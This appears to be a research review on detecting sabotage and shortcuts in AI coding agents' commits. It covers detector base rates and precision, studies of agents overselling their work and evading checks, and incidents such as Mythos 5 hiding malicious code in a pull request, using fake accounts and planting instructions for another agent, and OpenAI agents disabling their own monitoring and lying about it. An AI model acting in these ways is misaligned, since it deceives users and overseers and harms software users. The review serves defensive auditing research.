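The tests agents wrote often failed to improve coverage of their new code. Of the Python pull requests where coverage did not improve, 74.8% added tests, but those tests ran other code. In Java, many of the pull requests without improvement already had full coverage. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. The deletions came from fewer than 41 pull requests, so a few large clean-ups could account for most of them.

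Code that handles errors had the least test coverage. In Python, the tests missed 81% of the new lines in blocks that catch errors and 82% of those that raise one. Programs often refuse a bad request by raising an error, so the untested lines probably include some security checks.

People's pull requests have low test coverage too. In the 95 Java projects where Milanese et al. could measure it, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in people's, a difference well within the margin of error. A smaller share of agents' new tests lacked a check of their own (6.4%, compared with 10.6% of people's), but people's tests more often call helper code that may do the checking.

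A test can also contain a check but provide little evidence about the real program. Programmers often replace a component with a stand-in, called a mock, such as a pretend payment service that accepts every card. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one can keep passing after the real service has changed or broken.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million commits from 2025 for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The gap was narrower within projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In projects with 10 to 49, it was 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. The commits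 not attributed to agents may include some by agents that left no trace, which would make the true gap somewhat larger.

A mock can hide a fault as effectively as a loosened check. But more than a third of agents' test commits add a mock, so finding one is almost no evidence that the agent was trying to hide something.

### Security-related changes

Siddiq and colleagues searched the curated AIDev set for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 pull requests as security work, just under 4% of all pull requests in the set. Most added or extended protections such as logins and permissions (554) or repaired vulnerabilities (506). Others changed security settings (134) or updated outside packages (113), and 14 pull requests belong to two of these groups.

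Projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests that had reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the others. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest. Reviewers left an average of 2.5 comments on security-related pull requests, compared with 1.0 on the others. Siddiq and colleagues interpret these results as closer scrutiny, but the difference looks much smaller when each agent is considered separately.

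| Agent | Share that is security work | Merged, security | Merged, other | Median time, security | Median time, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

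Codex opened nearly two-thirds of all the pull requests. Few of them were security work and they usually got a decision within minutes, so Codex dominates the figures for non-security work. For each agent, security changes took at most about three and a half times as long to get a decision as its other changes, and for Codex and Cursor they were no less likely to be merged.

Size explains much of the remaining gap in merge rates between agents' security changes and their other changes. Siddiq and colleagues grouped the pull requests by description length and found no significant gap among those with short or medium descriptions. Among those with descriptions longer than 69 words, projects merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. The same projects merged 79.2% of people's security changes, a higher rate than for agents', but that comparison doesn't adjust for size.

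The main limitation for an auditor looking for weakened checks is that the researchers counted a pull request as security work only if its main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security problem. The sample would exclude a pull request in which an agent removed a permission check and called it a clean-up, so these figures describe how agents strengthen security, not how often they weaken it. Even in this sample, agents frequently changed login and permission code as part of a larger feature without presenting it as security work. Such a change is therefore not suspicious just because it has an ordinary description.

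### Bugs that surface later

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (July 2026) asked in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* whether agents' merged code causes more bugs than people's. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects, with equal numbers from each project and period. They searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", and used SZZ, a standard tracing method, to find the earlier commits that had introduced the repaired lines.

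The researchers divided each project's agent activity into four periods, and the share of pull requests with such a commit was lower for agents in all four. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible.

The tracing method is rather unreliable. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the same software, which had a precision of 39% and found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs. Errors on this scale could easily hide a moderate difference between agents and people.

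The method also counts only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so it would treat a pull request with an undiscovered planted flaw as clean. The rough similarity between the two groups is more useful to an auditor. If it holds, agents' work contains about as many honest mistakes as people's, and a deliberate flaw would be no easier to pick out in agents' work than in people's.

### Which older features carry over to agents

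These studies directly measure only two of the main features that the older detectors use, the size of changes and the rejection of proposals. They offer at best indirect evidence on the others.

**Size of change.** What counts as a normal size depends on the agent. In the Java projects, the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of code and the median human one 52. In the Python projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no overall difference in changed lines, but only because the agents differ in opposite directions. They used a measure called Cliff's delta,

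δ = P(the agent's is larger) − P(the person's is larger),

which compares one randomly chosen pull request from each group. It is 0 when neither tends to be larger and 1 when the agent's always is.

| Agent | Commits | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Devin | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Cursor | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Codex | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
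| Copilot | 0.17 | −0.19 | −0.17 |

A detector that compares each change with a project's average, as Anomalicious can, would probably raise more false alarms on Claude Code's changes than on Copilot's. If the detector instead compares each change with its author's average, that average mixes the agent's work with the developer's wherever the agent commits under the developer's name.

Agents differ even more in how often their proposals are rejected. In the Python projects, maintainers turned down 62% of Devin's pull requests, 46% of Cursor's, 31% of Copilot's, 24% of Claude Code's and 10% of Codex's, compared with about 15% of people's. Devin's overall rejection rate exceeds the 50% threshold at which Anomalicious counts rejections against an author, although the tool assesses each project separately.

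A rejection is also weaker evidence about an agent than one might assume. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe an analysis of 717 agent pull requests in which only 35.7% of the rejections were due to the agent failing to do the task correctly. A high rejection rate may reflect how people use an agent more than whether its code is safe.

**Account age.** None of these studies compares the ages of agents' and people's accounts, and it is unclear what such a comparison would mean. Kalu and colleagues' objection to reputation scores for agents also applies to account age, which doesn't reset when the model or the person giving the instructions changes.

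**File ownership.** These studies don't measure what share of a file's past commits came from an agent either, but Milanese et al. cite earlier work which found that people do most of the later maintenance on files that agents created. An agent's share of the commits to a file it created could therefore fall gradually without anything unusual having happened.

**First edit to a file.** The studies don't report how often agents edit files they have never touched before, but agents probably do so very often. The median project in the curated set has only two agent pull requests, so an agent has little chance to build a history with particular files. Anomalicious would either exempt such an agent as a newcomer or mark most of its edits as unfamiliar. In a project where an agent has made thousands of changes, this feature might rarely trigger an alert.

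**Working hours.** The studies measure how long reviews take but don't compare what time of day agents and people commit. An agent can finish a task long after its user has gone home, so a commit at an odd hour is a less obvious warning sign than it was in the PHP attack.

There is some evidence about bursts of activity, which Anomalicious also treats as suspicious. The 8,913 pull requests in mochilang/mochi would come to about 24 a day even if they were spread evenly over the year that the data span. An account with only two pull requests, each written within a single day, must have made at least half of its commits on one day, so it would fail the check for bursts however ordinary its work was.

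## How often agents misbehave in real use, and what that does to false alarms

Calculating a detector's precision requires a base rate, meaning how often tampering occurs. Studies of public pull requests don't provide one because nobody has labelled which pull requests contain tampering. The closest substitute comes from records of agents at work. In August 2026, researchers published an analysis that searched 8,600 real coding sessions for cases where agents misled their users or weakened the checks on their own work. A session is one conversation between a developer and an agent, plus the commands the agent ran.

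### Two behaviours in 8,600 sessions

Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the researchers' own use of coding agents. The researchers first looked for overselling, where a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. An agent that says the tests pass without having run them is overselling, even if nothing shows that they would fail. In one severe case, an agent had to interview its user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and committed a file that recorded them as the user's decisions.

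The second behaviour is monitor evasion, in which an agent reduces scrutiny of its own work without permission. It might switch off an automatic check, skip a required review or delete a failing test. In one severe case, a project required an approving review before any change could enter its main branch. The agent removed this requirement, merged its own change and then restored the requirement.

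Permission counts only if the user knew which check the agent would bypass, so "just get it done" is not enough. Telling the user afterwards does not excuse the bypass. Correcting a test that is really wrong is not evasion. In the online shop's case, a judge with the transcript might see the agent look up the tax rules, which the commit alone would not show.

Claude Opus 5 judged every transcript against written instructions for each behaviour. It marked a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching the main branch, or if the misconduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results. Its instructions were not to mark a case as severe if the transcript left the severity unclear.

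The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had called severe, and compared its answers with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check cases flagged as severe by arguing as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

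The study found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Some sessions may contain both, so between 1.9% and 3.7% contain at least one. The study doesn't report how often the final judge was wrong. The judge probably missed some cases, because the study's safeguards were mostly aimed at false alarms and the researchers say that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were hard to spot.

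The agents' reasoning mostly suggests impatience. Before switching off a check, they often described doing so as "pragmatic", especially when the change seemed small. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often agents commit sabotage.

### How much depends on the definition

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, measured misbehaviour differently, by looking for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They used 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies probably overlap. A language model first extracted 29,896 episodes. A sceptical second check is clearly worth having, because a second pass rejected 46% of these episodes even though the model had already been told to extract only well-supported cases. Often the rejected episodes concerned something the developer didn't mind, or something the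 agent hadn't done according to the log. Two experts later judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 38% involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction and 23% involved it reporting inaccurately on its own work. Inaccurate reports account for about 3,600 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. That upper limit is ten times the rate of severe overselling in the August study, partly because it includes honest but premature announcements of success. Only 11 episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. That count is uncertain because the model that labelled severity agreed with the experts only 64% of the time.

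The rate of misbehaviour can be anywhere from well under 0.1% to more than 10%, depending on what is counted. Tang and colleagues found that misbehaviour became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but that a growing share of it involved agents breaking instructions or reporting inaccurately. Their method only counts episodes that a developer noticed and complained about, so it can't detect successful sabotage.

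### From sessions to commits

The 2% rate is per session, so it can't be used in the precision formula as the share of an agent's commits that are bad. A session may produce no commits or dozens. If every session produced five commits and each bad session contained one bad commit, a 2% rate per session would be 0.4% per commit. Some misconduct never reaches the code, because the agent oversells its work only in conversation. Much of the code that agents write doesn't reach the history either. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of it survived into the final commits.

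*SWE-chat* (2026) explains that its sessions may not represent other users, because they come from early adopters who chose to publish their logs. The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, but a few sources can dominate a sample. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) narrowed an earlier version to 716 Claude Code sessions and found that a random 100 of them would include about 31 from a single repository.

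In the August study, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because this user's projects had detailed rules about review. Without that user, the rate would be closer to 1% than 1.9%, unless the user also supplied a large share of all the sessions. Many other sessions had no required check, so the agent had nothing to evade. In projects with strict rules, the rate could be well above 1.9%.

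The study also gives separate figures for each model, but these can't show which model behaves best, because each model's part of the data is non-random and people use different models for different tasks. For example, a model that people mostly use in projects with strict review has more opportunities to evade review. A fair comparison would need to give every model the same tasks.

### Counts of deliberate attacks

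Kokkonis and colleagues note that documented cases of deliberate backdoors are rare, so there isn't even a per-session rate for them. Any count also leaves out the backdoors nobody has found.

None of the published figures measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), for example, reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 41 releases in all. It includes only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many, so this isn't a full count. Attackers can also publish such a release directly to the package registry without leaving a commit in the project's repository.

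*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) counts 4,456 reports of malicious code in packages between 2017 and 2025, with annual reports rising from 38 in 2018 to 2,168 in 2024. The paper describes these as packages deliberately made to do harm, which is different from one bad commit in an honest project. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent developers about vulnerabilities in their dependencies concerned explicitly malicious activity. But one malicious package can trigger alerts in every project that uses it, so the figure is a poor guide to how many commits are malicious.

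In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured the rate of one other kind of deliberate attack, hidden instructions meant to turn someone else's AI agent against its owner. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Writing a comment is much easier than getting a backdoor into a project, so the rate for backdoors needn't be similar. Still, the result shows that deliberate attacks can be thousands of times rarer than the misconduct seen in coding sessions.

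### A worked example

This illustrative calculation assumes that 10 of 100,000 commits are malicious, a rate chosen for convenience, not taken from a study. It uses the published detection and false alarm rates of two detectors. Lily, which runs the changed program, caught 90% of backdoors planted in commits and raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless commits. The collaboration-graph detector of Ganz and colleagues caught 79% of past attacks, with an average false alarm rate of 10.75%.

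With Lily, 9 of the 10 malicious commits would raise an alarm, as would about 200 (0.2%) of the 99,990 harmless ones, so 9 of about 209 alarms would be real. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with 2% of commits bad.

| Bad commits in 100,000 | Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lily | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 10 | Collaboration graph | 8 | 10,749 | 0.07% |
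| 2,000 | Lily | 1,800 | 196 | 90% |
| 2,000 | Collaboration graph | 1,580 | 10,535 | 13% |

Each detector raises roughly the same number of false alarms in both halves, so the difference in precision comes almost entirely from the base rate. When bad commits are as rare as in the upper half, making them ten times rarer cuts precision about tenfold. If one commit in 100,000 were malicious, Lily's precision would be under 0.5%.

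Tiny projects inflate the collaboration graph's 10.75% false alarm rate. If 10 of 100,000 commits were malicious, the two lower estimates of that rate, 0.70% and 2.3%, would give precisions of 1.1% and 0.3%. Lily would still do better, but its 0.2% false alarm rate comes from repeated runs on only 432 different commits, which is a small basis for predictions about 100,000.

For half of Lily's alarms to be real if 10 of 100,000 commits were malicious, the detector could raise only nine false alarms, a rate of 0.009%. Researchers would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless commits without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.009%.

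The lower half of the table shows only what the same detection and false alarm rates would mean if bad commits were common. It doesn't predict how well the detectors would find the misconduct seen in coding sessions, because neither has been tested on test tampering.

Real searches have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues scanned 120,000 repositories with their tool MalTotal and initially flagged 1,553. Manual review cleared 502 of these, often because they were legitimate programs for controlling computers remotely. The false alarm rate was only about 0.4%, but a third of the flags were wrong. Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of GitHub text for suspicious phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing this kind of attack.

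### The work of checking alarms

Ganz and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether alarms are worth checking. Let r be the cost of reviewing one commit and d the damage from a malicious commit that gets through. Then

cost of checking every alarm = r × (true alarms + false alarms) + d × missed attacks

cost of checking nothing = d × (true alarms + missed attacks).

Checking alarms costs less than ignoring them when r / d, the cost of a review divided by the cost of the damage it could prevent, is less than the detector's precision. In the paper's example, a review takes two hours at $25 an hour and a data breach costs $1,400, so r / d is 3.6%. The detector's reported precision in the paper's test was 24%, so by this reasoning it would be worth using.

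However, 19 of the 6,656 commits in that test were malicious, a base rate nearly thirty times that of the worked example. At the example's rate of 10 in 100,000, Lily's precision would be 4%, barely above the 3.6% threshold, and the collaboration graph's would be far below it. But $1,400 is much too low an estimate of the damage from a backdoor in widely used software. If the damage were $1 million, the threshold would drop to 0.005%, and even the collaboration graph would be worth using.

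Reviewers' time and attention may be a tighter limit than money. If each alarm takes two hours to review, one person would need about ten weeks of full-time work for Lily's 209 alarms. The collaboration graph's 10,757 alarms would take about twelve years and turn up eight malicious commits. That is more than 1,300 false alarms for each real one, and a reviewer would probably stop taking alarms seriously long before getting through that many. Gonzalez and colleagues list infrequent alerts among the basic requirements for a detector of this kind.

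The time needed to review an alarm also varies. In tests on backdoored releases, Lily's reports averaged 12 lines of code or fewer for every program, even where two releases differed by more than two million lines. If an alarm only flags a commit as unusual, the reviewer has to read the whole change. If the detector blocks commits automatically, as Lily can, a false alarm rate of 0.2% would hold up one harmless commit in every 500.

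Another option is to rank commits by suspicion and have reviewers start at the top. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) tests this by using writing and coding style to look for commits made under another person's name. With the main method, a reviewer in the typical repository would read one harmless commit before reaching the impersonator's. In the worst repository, the reviewer would read 42% of the queue.

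These results come from repositories known to contain an impersonated commit. Most repositories presumably don't, and in those a reviewer would find no such commit at the top of the list and have no obvious place to stop. Ranking lets a team decide in advance how many commits to read, but it doesn't make sabotage any more common among those commits.

### Frequent shortcuts and rare sabotage

Suppose a team can check only 200 randomly chosen alarms from the collaboration graph. If 2% of commits were bad, about 26 of those alarms would be real cases. That might be enough to show which projects or instructions lead agents to take shortcuts, and the team could then change the instructions or add a check. If only 10 commits in 100,000 were malicious, there would be about a one in seven chance that the 200 alarms included any of them.

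Common misconduct is also easier to follow up than sabotage, which may need only one commit. Tang and colleagues found problems in 52% of sessions that came right after a problem session in the same repository, compared with 34% of those that came after a session without one. One confirmed case is therefore a good reason to look at an agent's neighbouring work.

Missing a backdoor also matters more than missing a skipped test. A team that wants to know how often its agents skip tests can tolerate a detector that misses a fifth of the cases, as long as the team knows roughly how many it misses, but a detector that misses two of ten backdoors leaves those two in the software.

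A project could also contain both shortcuts and sabotage. If 100,000 commits included 2,000 shortcuts and 10 acts of sabotage, a detector that caught 79% of each would find 1,580 shortcuts and about 8 acts of sabotage. Its precision would look respectable, but almost all of its correct flags would be shortcuts. A reviewer who had just confirmed a few hundred shortcuts could easily mistake a deliberately weakened security check for another.

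## Incidents in which people or agents tried to slip code past reviewers

Reviewers don't learn to recognise sabotage by confirming shortcuts, and few published accounts of sabotage describe both the public record at the time and how the attempt was discovered. The best-documented cases are the backdoor a person planted in XZ Utils and an AI agent's attack on an open-source project during a government test. OpenAI has also reported agents that weakened its safety monitoring, and another agent got code merged into well-known projects without disclosing that it was an AI.

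### XZ Utils

The XZ Utils backdoor was in a compression library, but it targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. As Nealon explains, sshd doesn't depend on the library. Many Linux distributions modify sshd to work with systemd, which does depend on the library, so the library loads along with sshd. An auditor who read every commit in sshd's own history would have found no sign of the backdoor.

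| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Someone creates the GitHub account JiaT75 and starts contributing to other projects |
| January 2022 | JiaT75 writes a first commit for XZ Utils, which enters the repository in July |
| April 2022 | JiaT75 begins contributing regularly |
| December 2022 | JiaT75 merges a pull request that nobody else has reviewed |
| 23 February 2024 | JiaT75 releases version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
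| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reports the backdoor |

For most of this time, the account looked like a productive volunteer in the public record. Most of its legitimate work was good enough that the project kept it after the attack. The record also showed the unreviewed merges and quick rise to maintainer that Nealon later searched for.

Some of the warning signs were in emails rather than commits. Nealon quotes a timeline by Evan Boehs, another software engineer, which places JiaT75's first commit three days after emails pressing the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to add another. Nealon's own dates differ slightly. GitHub's website doesn't show author and committer dates separately, and Nealon suspects that this misled earlier writers. An auditor who relies on the website could misdate events by months and put them in the wrong order.

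Freund found the backdoor while investigating why SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, not through an audit. Freund did not claim to be a security researcher and at first took this for an ordinary performance problem. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund might have had no reason to look. By the time Freund found the backdoor, the version containing it had been public for five weeks and had begun to reach popular Linux distributions.

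The history was much more useful after the discovery, because investigators knew which account to examine. They could work out which of its commits were malicious and when it had gained control. Nealon suggests using similar searches to investigate past attacks, which is easier than finding an unknown attacker.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

JiaT75 spent two years preparing, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project within about 34 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well such models can attack computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In each run, an agent had to complete a challenge such as finding protected data.

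AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people outside the test, because AISI had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
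|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these figures don't show how much more prone Mythos 5 is to such behaviour. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

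Some tasks also contained a mistake. Agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that these instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

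### The malicious pull request

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub. It searched GitHub for software the machine might be downloading and settled on a project called myNetwork because of coincidences, such as a developer's email domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The project's developers had no connection with AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into the project and wait for the test machine to install it.

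The agent hid malicious code in a pull request alongside a working bug fix. If the maintainer had merged it, the code would have compromised anyone working on the project and, later, anyone who downloaded the finished program. The agent also emailed developers under false names and planted hidden instructions for the maintainer's own coding agent.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this. It replaced the code, rewrote its branch's history to remove the earlier version, and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to report that an independent check had found no malware. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), the agent planned to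 post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated.

This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that replies from two accounts had raised doubts about the original finding. Demir did not realise that both accounts belonged to an AI agent. Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help assess it, which confirmed that the code was malicious. The check carried some risk, because the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons.

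AISI found out separately, when its general network security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The monitoring that raised it did not track pull requests. AISI has since introduced live monitoring of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

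The alert may not have ended this attack. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the run ended when the agent exhausted its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. The agent was still pressing the maintainers to accept the code. The code stayed out of the project because one person read it carefully and a maintainer took the warning seriously. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

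### What an auditor could have seen

An audit of myNetwork's main branch would find no trace of the attack, because the maintainer never merged the code. The agent had already replaced the commits on its own branch, and AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Removing it protects other people but leaves researchers with one fewer real example for testing detectors.

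While the pull request was open, the record also showed that the account was new and had no history in the project. The title, "Fix crash by adding fallback", accurately described the bug fix but left out the rest of the change. Anomalicious would probably have rated the author as untrusted, but that alone would not normally make it flag a commit.

The endorsement from a second account is a stronger clue, and it resembles the pressure on Collin in the XZ case. Both clues are outside the code, so a detector that reads only commits would miss them. A detector that treats approving comments as evidence of safety would have rated the agent's pull request as safer.

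Reading the code was the most direct way to catch the attack, and the better language models might have caught it that way without a person's prompting. Claude's help for Demir is only weak evidence of this, because Demir already suspected the code and had chosen what to ask about, while a model reviewing thousands of ordinary pull requests has no such hint.

### What the agent believed

The pull request counts as covert sabotage if the agent knew it could harm real people. In August 2026 AISI could not say whether the agent knew this. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the situation as real and sometimes as part of the test.

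Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack to test whether Mythos 5 would act differently when given added evidence that the situation was real. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet's responses so that no real person was involved. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether attacking would harm anyone and whether it was within the task's limits.

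After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was not allowed, but even with all 16 additions it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that such a prohibition would normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions, where a model might take it more seriously.

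Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were frequently poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude Code, but a person who uses Claude Code would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. If these mistakes had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

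Järviniemi and colleagues take this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already named motivated reasoning as one cause of this and other incidents. Anthropic also suggests a kind of "momentum", in which the agent's notes and earlier actions imply that somebody has already approved its course, so it carries on. The two explanations are compatible, and both make it hard to judge whether the agent is sincere, since a model that persuades itself that its victims are fictional is not clearly lying or mistaken.

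The replays were simulations, and models that correctly suspected this may have been more willing to attack. This weakness is hard to avoid. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended partly on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

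The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. It is unclear how the model would behave if it did not think it might be in a test.

The agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of that goal. Its aim was similar to that of an agent that edits a test to get a passing grade. But its pull request looked like a saboteur's, because it used a genuine fix as cover and the agent tried to remove the evidence afterwards. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent with an ordinary goal will leave only clumsy, unconcealed traces, as most agents in the test-gaming experiments did.

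### OpenAI's agents and their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence (an agent trying too hard to complete its task), but also that it had no satisfying explanation.

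Routine instructions would not count as permission under the standard used in the August study of coding sessions. The agents' motive is less clear than the breach. Excessive persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle, but it explains a false denial afterwards less well, unless the agent had lost track of what it had done.

Outside auditors had no public record to examine, and what is known comes from OpenAI's own account. If a company stores its monitoring settings in a repository, a change to them might appear there, and it would look much like any other loosened check. The commit would show the altered setting, whatever the agent later said about it, but not that the instruction behind the change was about something else.

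### An undisclosed agent with merged contributions

A contributor can also gain trust without anyone knowing that it is an AI. In February 2026, an autonomous agent was operating on GitHub as "Kai Gritun" without disclosing there that it was an AI. Within two weeks of creating its account, it opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, published by the security company Socket. Maintainers merged several of them, including some in Nx, a tool for building large software projects, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which adds rules to a program that checks JavaScript code.

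The concern here is undisclosed authorship; no backdoor is known. The maintainers who merged the code may have judged it correctly, but they did not know who was behind the account. A project that asks contributors to disclose AI use, or that reviews agents' work differently, could not have applied its rules to this account.

A single project would notice little, because the account's 103 pull requests were spread over 95 repositories. Most projects would have seen exactly one, a small fix from a newcomer. The pattern of about seven pull requests a day across unrelated projects is obvious only to someone who looks at the account's activity across GitHub. Nealon's search for unreviewed merges would not have found it either, because the agent was not merging its own work.

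The agent also contacted maintainers directly, and Gooding's headline gives this as much prominence as the merged code. Such messages don't appear in a repository's history. The pressure on Collin and the emails to myNetwork's developers didn't appear in those projects' commits either.

JiaT75 took ten months to go from a first commit to merging code without review. The agent Kai Gritun had contributions accepted but did not gain the right to merge its own. Still, in two weeks it built the sort of record that makes a stranger look established. The security reputation that Kalu and colleagues propose would give an agent an incentive to build such a record, although its account's newness would count against it at first.

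### Attempts that nobody caught

These cases show that such attempts happen, but not how often. The list includes only attempts that somebody noticed, and those are probably not typical. As a hypothetical example, if attackers made 20 clumsy attempts and 100 careful ones in a year, and reviewers caught half of the clumsy ones and 1% of the careful ones, the public would know of ten clumsy attempts and one careful one. The other 109 would go undetected, and people could wrongly conclude from the known cases that most attackers are clumsy and that review works fairly well.

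The known attacks had conspicuous features. The XZ backdoor slowed logins. Mythos 5 argued in public, used a network that AISI was watching for, and kept going after a refusal. An agent that submitted one flawed pull request and moved on after a rejection would have given Demir and AISI much less to notice.

Even a company with complete records of its agents' work can miss serious incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for incidents in which its models had reached real systems without permission, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff preparing material for an outside reviewer came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

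Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents, none of which involved slipping code past a reviewer, and no others of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins, which normally leave an address in the log, but less so about subtle flaws in code, which need not involve the internet.

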